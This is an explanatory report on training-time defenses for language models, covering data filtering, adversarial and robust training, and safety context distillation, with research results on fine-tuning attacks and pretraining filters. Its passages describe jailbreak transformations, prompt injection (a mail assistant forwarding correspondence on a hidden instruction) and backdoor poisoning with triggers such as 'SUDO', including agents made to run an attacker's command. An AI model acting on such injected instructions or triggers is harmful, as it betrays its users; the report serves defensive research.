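# Data filtering, adversarial training, robust training and safety context distillation as defenses for language models

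## The attacks, the four defenses and how they are measured

Large language models generate text one fragment at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies offer them as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that read email or browse the web. Some of what the models learn could help a user commit fraud or build a weapon, so developers train them to refuse certain requests, and other people look for ways around that training.

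A developer can defend a language model with separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs, or by changing how the model is trained. Researchers often study four changes to training. Data filtering removes harmful text from the training data. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks during training, and robust training alters the learning rule so that attacks do less damage. Safety context distillation trains a model to behave without a safety prompt as it does with one. These defenses apply at different stages of building a model and protect against different attackers.

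### From raw text to a model that refuses

The first and longest stage is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, also called its weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) explains that the model writes text by adding its predicted token to the sequence and predicting again from the longer sequence.

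Pretraining needs a great deal of text but no human labels. A model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens for efficient training, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems published by the US standards institute NIST. Developers therefore scrape much of the text from the internet, and nobody reads all of it.

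Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions in the same style. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. To build InstructGPT, an early assistant model, OpenAI first fine-tuned a base model on a small set of high-quality example answers. People then compared pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learned from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model generated its own answers and learned to produce ones that the reward model scored highly. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

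Developers teach models to refuse with the same tools. *Breaking Down the Defenses* (Chowdhury, Islam et al., 2024) describes how Meta did this for its Llama 2 models. The company collected prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, paired them with safe responses, and mixed the pairs into the fine-tuning data. It also trained a safety reward model on comparisons that favored the safest of several answers, and used that model during RLHF.

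None of this deletes what a model learned in pretraining. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still hold the relevant chemistry in its weights; it has learned to refuse certain kinds of requests. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways in which this training fails. Sometimes the safety training doesn't cover a request that the model can still understand, as when a user writes it in Base64, a scheme for encoding data as letters and digits. In other cases, the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, and it follows the instruction.

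### Four attacks, by what the attacker can touch

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers on generative AI by what they control: the queries sent to a model, the outside material it processes, its training data, or the model itself. The four attacks that matter for training-based defenses correspond to these categories.

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model's developer trained it to refuse, using only the prompt. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research, define the attack as a transformation T that turns a harmful request P into a disguised prompt T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response to T(P) fulfills the intent of P. The transformation may be a role-play story, an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure", or a translation into a language that the safety training barely covered. It may also be a string of near-gibberish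 that an optimization program found by testing which tokens make compliance more likely. This search works best with full access to a model's parameters, but the strings often work on other models too, so an attacker can develop them on an open-weight model and try them on a closed one.

In a prompt injection, the attacker controls something the model will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The victim is usually the user. For example, a mail assistant may open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's correspondence to a stranger, and follow it. The weakness comes from the design of language models, which receive instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that someone typed into a form. They call this attack *indirect* prompt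 injection, and also use "prompt injection" for cases where a user overrides an application's built-in instructions.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns a behavior the attacker chose. Scraped data makes this feasible. For example, some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. Later training stages are also exposed, since fine-tuning examples and human preference ratings may come from many contributors whom the developer hardly knows. The aim is often a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. In Xu and Parhi's example, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative works normally unless the input contains the string "xyz123", in which case it gives the wrong answer. A backdoor can also serve as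 a jailbreak if the planted behavior is to comply with anything that follows the trigger.

A fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. A little training can restore what post-training suppressed. Chowdhury and colleagues report an experiment in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on just ten items of personal information. Of 1,000 other personal details the researchers sought, the model disclosed none before fine-tuning and 650 correctly afterwards. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on innocuous data can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the user intends no harm.

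A good score against one of these attacks is weak evidence of how a defense will perform against the others. Xu and colleagues, for instance, evaluate jailbreaks on the assumption that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model or access its training data. This is reasonable for a chatbot behind a company's interface, but it greatly underestimates attackers when the model's weights are public, because they can fine-tune it.

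### Where each defense acts

| Defense | Stage | Main attacks addressed | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining or fine-tuning | Fine-tuning attacks that revive dangerous knowledge; data poisoning | The training text |
| Adversarial training | Mostly post-training | Jailbreaks; prompt injection | The inputs, embeddings or activations on which the model trains |
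| Robust training | Any stage of training | Data poisoning; fine-tuning attacks; some jailbreaks | The learning rule or the internal representations |
| Safety context distillation | Post-training | Harmful requests, including some jailbreaks | The answers that the model learns to give |

Data filtering has two uses. A developer may remove text on a subject such as dangerous biology, so that the model never learns it and a later fine-tuning attack has less knowledge to restore. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents pretraining filters as a tamper-resistant safeguard of this kind for open-weight models. A developer may also look for examples that an attacker planted. This is harder in one respect, because a text on weapons is recognizable by its subject, while an attacker has good reason to make a poisoned example look ordinary.

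Data filtering changes the training data before the model learns from it, so its effects remain in the weights when someone downloads them. It differs from the input filters that many companies run at deployment. An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model such as Meta's Llama Guard, that checks each prompt as it arrives and blocks suspicious ones. It requires no retraining and does not change the main model, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

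Adversarial training comes from research on image classifiers, and researchers usually write it as a problem of minimizing a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x′ near x of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is an input, y is the right output, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from y. The inner step searches for an altered input x′ on which the model does worst. The outer step changes θ so that the model does better on x′, and the two steps alternate. For a chatbot, x′ might be a jailbreak prompt and y a refusal. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed by tiny continuous amounts as an image's pixels can, so the inner step must search an enormous number of combinations. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) lists the usual shortcuts,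 including greedy token substitution and attacks on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

"Robust training" is the least clearly defined of the four terms. Chowdhury and colleagues mention it alongside adversarial training in their conclusion but do not define it. Maloyan uses it to cover adversarial training, training on randomly altered copies of the data, and regularization, which adds a term to the loss that penalizes unwanted sensitivity. One such penalty grows when random noise in the input changes the model's output. This method takes less computation than searching for the worst input but, according to Maloyan, tends to protect less well against deliberate attacks.

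NIST uses the term "robust training" more narrowly. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for it, but their chapter on poisoning distinguishes it from data cleaning. In robust training, the developer keeps the suspect examples and modifies the training algorithm to reduce their influence. One method trains several models and combines their predictions by voting. Another trims the loss by excluding the examples the model fits worst, which may well be the poisoned ones. Vassilev and colleagues cover adversarial training in a different chapter, among the defenses against altered inputs.

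In this report, robust training means changes to the learning rule or to a model's internal representations that limit the effect of attacks through poisoning, jailbreaks or later fine-tuning. It excludes adversarial training. This definition is wider than NIST's and narrower than Maloyan's. Some methods resemble adversarial training because they simulate a fine-tuning attack during training to prepare the model for it. They count as robust training here because the simulated attacker changes the weights rather than the input.

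Safety context distillation trains a model to respond as if its prompt opened with a line such as "You are a responsible and safe assistant," which often improves its behavior. The developer puts that line, s, before a request x, records the model's answer y, and then fine-tunes the model to give y in response to x alone. This training moves p(y | x) toward what p(y | s, x) was before fine-tuning. The model then no longer needs the safety prompt at deployment, at least to the extent that the training generalizes to requests outside the training set.

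### What the numbers mean

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

In large tests, another language model usually judges whether each attack succeeded. Xu and colleagues measure a judge's bias as the gap between the ASR based on its labels and the ASR based on human reviewers' labels. If the reviewers label 40 of 100 attempts as successes and the judge labels 55, the error is 15 percentage points, which can easily exceed the difference between two competing defenses. ASR also depends on how attempts are counted. An attack with an ASR of 1% per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, if the tries are independent.

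To express how much a defense helps, Xu and colleagues use the defense success rate:

Defense success rate = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before

If a defense lowers the ASR from 60% to 6%, the result is (60 − 6) ÷ 60 = 0.9. A value of 1 means that the defense stopped every attack that used to work, and a negative value means that it raised the ASR. Because the measure is relative, a fall from 10% to 1% also scores 0.9, so the remaining ASR (6% in the first case, 1% in the second) is worth reporting too.

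Neither measure shows whether a model is useful. A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an ASR of zero and a defense success rate of 1, even though it is useless. Xu and colleagues examined 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 used success rate alone to evaluate attacks. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points to a subtler problem. A model that begins every reply by refusing gets a perfect score on the usual safety tests, but these tests don't measure whether it could correct itself after starting an unsafe answer.

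Two further measurements close most of the gap:

False refusal rate = legitimate requests refused over a mistaken safety concern ÷ all legitimate requests

Utility change = score on ordinary tasks with the defense − score without it

A model that falls from 70% to 67% on a mathematics test has a utility change of −3 points. Researchers call such a loss a safety tax when safety training causes it. A model can refuse harmless requests without losing utility. For example, it may keep its full mathematics score but refuse to explain how to kill a stuck process on a computer because the word "kill" triggered a refusal. The comparison should also include the computation each defense requires. Defenses that act through fine-tuning add little computation to each answer, but they require extra training for every new model.

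Often no defense is best on every measure. One may let fewer attacks succeed while another preserves more of the model's ability, so the choice depends on how the model will be used. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting defenses on both measures to show the trade-off.

### Static and adaptive attacks

An ASR also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A static attack is fixed in advance, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts run against every model. An adaptive attack is revised by the attacker in response to the defense. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a defense can pass them by fitting the particular prompts on the list. Researchers working on image classifiers encountered this problem repeatedly. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later got past thirteen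 published defenses with attacks designed for each one.

An attack by Maloyan is designed to change the verdict of a language model that grades other models' answers. A program writes 50 variants of a prompt, submits them, and scores each for success and for resemblance to the original text. It then recombines the best variants, swaps in synonyms and paraphrases, and repeats the process for 20 generations, for a total of 1,000 queries. The method needs no access to the target's internals, and it reached an ASR of 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google.

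A search like this is adaptive if the tester runs it against the defended model, because it then gets feedback from the defense and can work around it. If the tester runs it against the undefended model and later replays the successful prompts on the defended one, the test is static, however clever the search was. The same distinction applies to attacks that don't use prompts. An adaptive poisoner writes examples that will pass the developer's filter, and an adaptive fine-tuning attacker tries other datasets, learning rates and training lengths until the safeguard fails.

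## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

Fine-tuning attacks are often quick because post-training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, call what post-training adds a "wrapper" and found that a little further training on a relevant task restores the underlying ability.

Pretraining filters aim to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, because nobody can trick it into revealing what it never learned. Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, as Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But when Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025, no developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute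 (AISI) and Oxford, built a filter, trained models with and without it, and attacked the models.

They targeted knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, they worked instead with what they call proxy knowledge, which is facts about virology and laboratory technique that are closely related to the dangerous material but fairly harmless themselves. A public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio measures how much of this proxy knowledge a model has.

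### A million documents through the filter

The pretraining corpus held about 410 million documents, too many to examine closely, so the filter starts with a simple text search. O'Brien and colleagues built the list of search terms by having Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers on proxy subjects and extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. They kept a term only if papers on proxy subjects accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology. The final blocklist has 6,178 terms, which include "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola) but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

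A document with two or more of these terms can go on to a second stage, where a classifier estimates the probability that it contains proxy knowledge. The team trained the classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labeled documents. Most of the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, so the team had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognize the same facts in other forms.

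Of every million documents in the pretraining corpus, about 915,800 pass the blocklist and go straight into the training data. The "strong" filter has no second stage and discards the other 84,200. Despite its name, the "weak" filter in the main experiments also discards all of them at this point, because it uses the classifier only during annealing, a short final phase of pretraining on higher-quality text with many more scientific papers. The table shows what happens to a million documents from each phase.

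| Per million documents | Main pretraining | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the blocklist | 915,800 | 906,400 |
| Contain two or more blocklist terms | 84,200 | 93,600 |
| Removed by the strong filter | 84,200 | 93,600 |
| Removed by the weak filter | 84,200 | 49,600 |

Most of the 84,200 documents were probably harmless. The team had Llama 3.3 70B classify about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it labeled about 8,500 of them, or 11%, as proxy knowledge. At that rate, the strong filter removes about eight harmless documents for each proxy document. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err toward removing too much, and the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents in their evaluation sets.

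They also set the classifier to be cautious. Its cutoff was 0.0105, so the weak filter removed an annealing document even if the classifier rated it 98% likely to be harmless. The team also trained a model with two-stage filtering throughout and a cutoff of 0.5. That filter removed just 0.94% of pretraining documents, close to the share expected from Llama's judgments. The team released this model but unfortunately left it out of the main tests, which would have shown how much of the over-filtering was necessary.

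Filtering adds little computation to training. Two-stage filtering of the whole corpus, including building the classifier, added 0.83% to the computation for one training run, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% came from using Llama to write synthetic examples for the classifier.

### What the filtered models knew

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Each training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. The team repeated some documents in the filtered datasets so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

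A model can beat the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, because the longest of the four answers is correct 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had three other models pick answers without seeing the questions, and removed the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868 harder ones. They also made a cloze version of the test, in which the model receives the question without the list of choices and a program checks which of the four answers the model rates most probable.

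| Training data | Multiple choice, hard subset | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage filter in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models score about as well as guessing on the cloze test. On multiple choice, they keep roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The team suspects that this remaining lead partly reflects skill at multiple-choice tests. The gaps between the three filters are about as large as sampling error on 868 questions, so this column is not a reliable basis for ranking them.

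The filtered models showed no clear loss of unrelated ability. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain of almost two points came from one of the four tests, in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by 1.7 points. Part of that loss may be an intended effect of the filter, since MMLU includes virology and college biology.

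A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after applying the blocklist to them. Both models improved by about two points on the hard questions and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model seems to lack the biology facts.

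The filtered model has less dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered one, but the unfiltered one didn't have much. It scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 72.4%. The team spent its money on filtering experiments instead of longer training. A model trained on far more text also has more chances to learn a subject from whatever the filter misses.

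### Ten thousand steps of hostile fine-tuning

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 24,453 papers on proxy subjects, including papers that the test's writers had used to make their questions. They trained on the collection twice, for 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards against tampering had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

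The filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no special biology content restored the proxy knowledge of the models with circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

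This is a large improvement, but over a very low standard. The attack took 34 processor-hours (17 hours on two processors), compared with roughly 15,600 to train the model. It used 305 million tokens, equal to about 0.06% of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more with little extra effort.

They are more hopeful that the need for good data will hinder attackers. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge should be harder to collect than a harmless proxy. A reader might object that this figure shouldn't carry much weight, since it includes expert-written questions that an attacker doesn't need.

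The papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. No one has yet measured how much hostile data an attacker needs, or of what quality.

### When the facts are in the prompt

Without fine-tuning, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on cloze questions. Circuit breaking also did better when the attacker put 16 solved examples in the prompt, while filtering did better on average against text strings found by an optimization program.

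Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another language model write a hard question about each. They then tested models on the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. A chatbot with a search tool can likewise use dangerous material that it finds online. The team adds that such an attack gives a person limited help, because anyone who can run the search can also read the results. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a long technical paper that the user couldn't follow alone.

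Models with circuit breaking mostly failed these open-book questions, even though the prompt contained the answer, because the method interferes with how a model processes the subject. The two defenses therefore complement each other. Models with both resisted the solved-example attack and attacks on their internal activations better than models with filtering alone, and performed about as well on the other tests.

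The team then combined the attacks by fine-tuning each model on the biology papers and supplying the abstract in the prompt. No defense withstood this, including filtering and circuit breaking together. The fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplied information that the filter had removed. Anyone with the weights of an open model can carry out both attacks.

Besides filtering out knowledge, the team tried teaching the model falsehoods. It had a language model rewrite the biology papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the annealing data. This slowed the fine-tuning attack slightly on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised the model's score on other tests. The researchers suspect the fake papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

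### Filtering words instead of documents

*Deep Ignorance* and *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, both remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford credit both with suppressing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but argue that a document is too coarse a unit. They point to GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training text. A document filter must either let such phrases through or discard a lot of good text to catch them.

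Their alternative filters individual tokens. One version, loss masking, lets the model read the forbidden tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. The other, removal, masks the loss too, but also replaces each forbidden token with a blank marker so the model doesn't see it.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Labeling the tokens was the hard part, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activations into features, many of which respond to one recognizable topic. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with some medical activation, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the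 last word. Running this tool over an entire corpus would take far too much compute, so they labeled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier that reads the text in both directions.

They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a loss of computing efficiency:

Compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

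At the largest model size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering gave a smaller slowdown of about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, and one told a user that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

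Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filters against fine-tuning attacks than *Deep Ignorance* did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's representations of forbidden text toward random noise, by counting the tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 13 times as many tokens against token removal as against RMU, three times as many against loss masking, and only one and a half times as many against document filtering. The two studies differ in subject, model size, filter and measure, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not hold for document filters in general.

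The slowdown from filtering grew with model size, but larger models also needed proportionally less hostile training to recover, whatever the defense. RMU weakened faster than filtering as models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that the growth in slowdown may reverse at some point if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter or from material in the prompt.

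When the researchers randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering considerably less effective. A stricter cutoff can compensate for a poor classifier by discarding more text, but this weakens the model's overall performance.

### Harmful knowledge and harmful tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and general willingness to help with harm. Li and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), and Maini and colleagues, who built SafeLM, trained models on data without toxic or harmful text. According to *Deep Ignorance*, after safety fine-tuning these models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Li and colleagues also found that a model trained on a smaller amount of toxic text was worse at recognizing toxicity and harder to train to refuse properly. A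 model trained on plenty of toxic text can distinguish it from other text, and later training can use that ability.

SafeLM rewrites much of the unsafe material instead of deleting it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the procedure. A program scores web documents for risk. Moderately unsafe documents become safe versions of the same text with more context. The worst become conversations in which an assistant refuses, or educational articles about why the content is harmful. The model still learns that these subjects exist, along with an appropriate way to respond to them.

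Shang and colleagues, who wanted to transfer SafeLM's safety to other models, compared it with SmolLM2, an ordinary model that also has 1.7 billion parameters. They gave both the same safety post-training and then fine-tuned them on grade-school math problems. After the fine-tuning, SmolLM2 complied with many more harmful requests than before, while SafeLM largely kept its refusals. But SafeLM averaged 27.4% on three tests of general ability, substantially less than SmolLM2. Rewriting web text is also expensive, and a developer has to pretrain a new model to benefit from it.

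O'Brien and colleagues attacked a filtered model from Maini's team with harmful examples instead of mathematics problems. The model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered version, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well. The models were small, so the finding may not apply to large ones.

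O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the difference depends on what an attacker has to restore. The steps for modifying a virus are precise, and only a small part of the training data contains them. A model trained without those documents can't work out the steps from its general knowledge of language. Rudeness and eagerness to comply are tendencies that require no particular facts, so a model can learn them from almost any text in which people are rude or do as they are told. The evidence so far fits this hypothesis.

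Rathi and Radford report a finding that seems at first to conflict with this. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. So removing medical knowledge made this model easier to correct. They suggest that it only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut doesn't work for toxic text, which combines common words in offensive ways. Even for medicine, the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other. The model with document filtering also refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

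### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro lost so little

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the best in the world. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights, because it did not want them to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot also trained a version with that material left in. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

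Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57 points on its predecessor, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of those points. They did double the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But this would hardly slow an attacker who can choose among open models, since Moonshot itself reports that a rival model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%.

One likely reason is that Moonshot filtered later in training than *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered from the first token. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training added. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed security material from mid-training, which corresponds to annealing, and from reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training reinforces its successes. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining apparently stayed in the weights.

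Hacking is also more of a skill than a body of facts. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and a programmer who can follow a large program closely and work out why it goes wrong already has most of the skills needed to exploit a flaw. Maier reports that nobody at Moonshot had set out to teach the model to hack, and that the ability grew as post-training expanded. To remove it by filtering, the company might have had to remove much of the model's ability to program, which customers pay for.

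Missing knowledge can lower scores on this test only a little, because the model receives the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts. The test resembles the open-book questions on which filtered biology models did well. Moonshot published only one comparison with and without the filtering, which isn't enough to tell how much each of these causes contributed.

The released model was still strong at hacking despite the cuts. AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practicing attacks). No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

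### Knowledge that defenders need

Filtering withholds knowledge from people who want to stop an outbreak as well as from those who want to cause one. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine" and "virological surveillance", and a model that has read little about either will be less useful to a public health laboratory. In computer security, defenders need almost all the same knowledge as attackers, since both look for the same flaws. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, but each point a model loses on the hacking test because of Moonshot's filter presumably makes it less useful for this work too.

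Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted users a complete one without pretraining twice. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so the developer could teach the filtered model the missing subject afterwards. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a simpler approach, in which a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. This would work because the model can still use facts it finds in its prompt, which is otherwise the filter's main weakness. The company would have to run the model on its own computers, because once the weights are public, anyone can attach their own database.

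## Filtering poisoned and unsafe training examples

Poisoned documents are harder to filter out than documents about virology, because they can be on any topic and there may be only a few hundred of them.

### How 250 documents plant a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained 72 models on text with planted documents to find out how few an attacker needs to poison a model.

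Each planted document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. It behaves normally on other text, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. For each size, the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter. In extra runs, the two smaller sizes trained on half or twice as much clean text. The team measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict:

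perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | earlier tokens))

A rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text was visibly garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training.

The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the text. Clean text also never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model a different response to it, which probably helps the attacker too.

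In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The pretraining result covers only simple behavior. Besides gibberish, the team tested a switch from English to German, which faded slowly when training continued on clean text. The team did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive post-training. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant vulnerable code or to bypass safeguards.

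A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into command-line agents using clean post-training data. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary-looking trigger, and on 10.5% of prompts with a rare string as the trigger.

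This backdoor survived post-training, but at 0.1% the attacker needed roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again in 32 tries. That figure comes from a single training run. Attackers may therefore need more than 250 documents for some kinds of backdoor.

An attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They worked on saved copies of pages, so they posted nothing online. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters for format, language and quality:

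0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Pages with planted comments passed the filters about as often as pages with real comments.

### What a developer needs in order to find poison

Deduplication requires the least knowledge. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that software compares documents by the words and short phrases they share and removes those that overlap too much. Developers do this anyway because repeated text can harm training. It should stop an attacker who posts the same page many times. But when Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to their filters, it made no difference, probably because each comment was on a page whose other text was unique.

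Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted claims, because a rewriter that keeps a document's meaning also keeps its false claims.

Anomaly detection relies on poisoned examples differing from the rest. A model converts each example into a list of numbers, and software looks for outliers. One version, called spectral signatures, looks for unusual directions in these numbers and removes the suspicious examples, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). The developer needs a numerical representation in which poisoned examples stand out, and must choose a cutoff, which amounts to guessing how much of the data is poisoned.

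*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on a poisoned fine-tuning dataset. The researchers set each detector to flag 2% of the examples, the share of poison in the original mixture, which a real developer wouldn't know. Even with this advantage, most configurations caught no poisoned examples.

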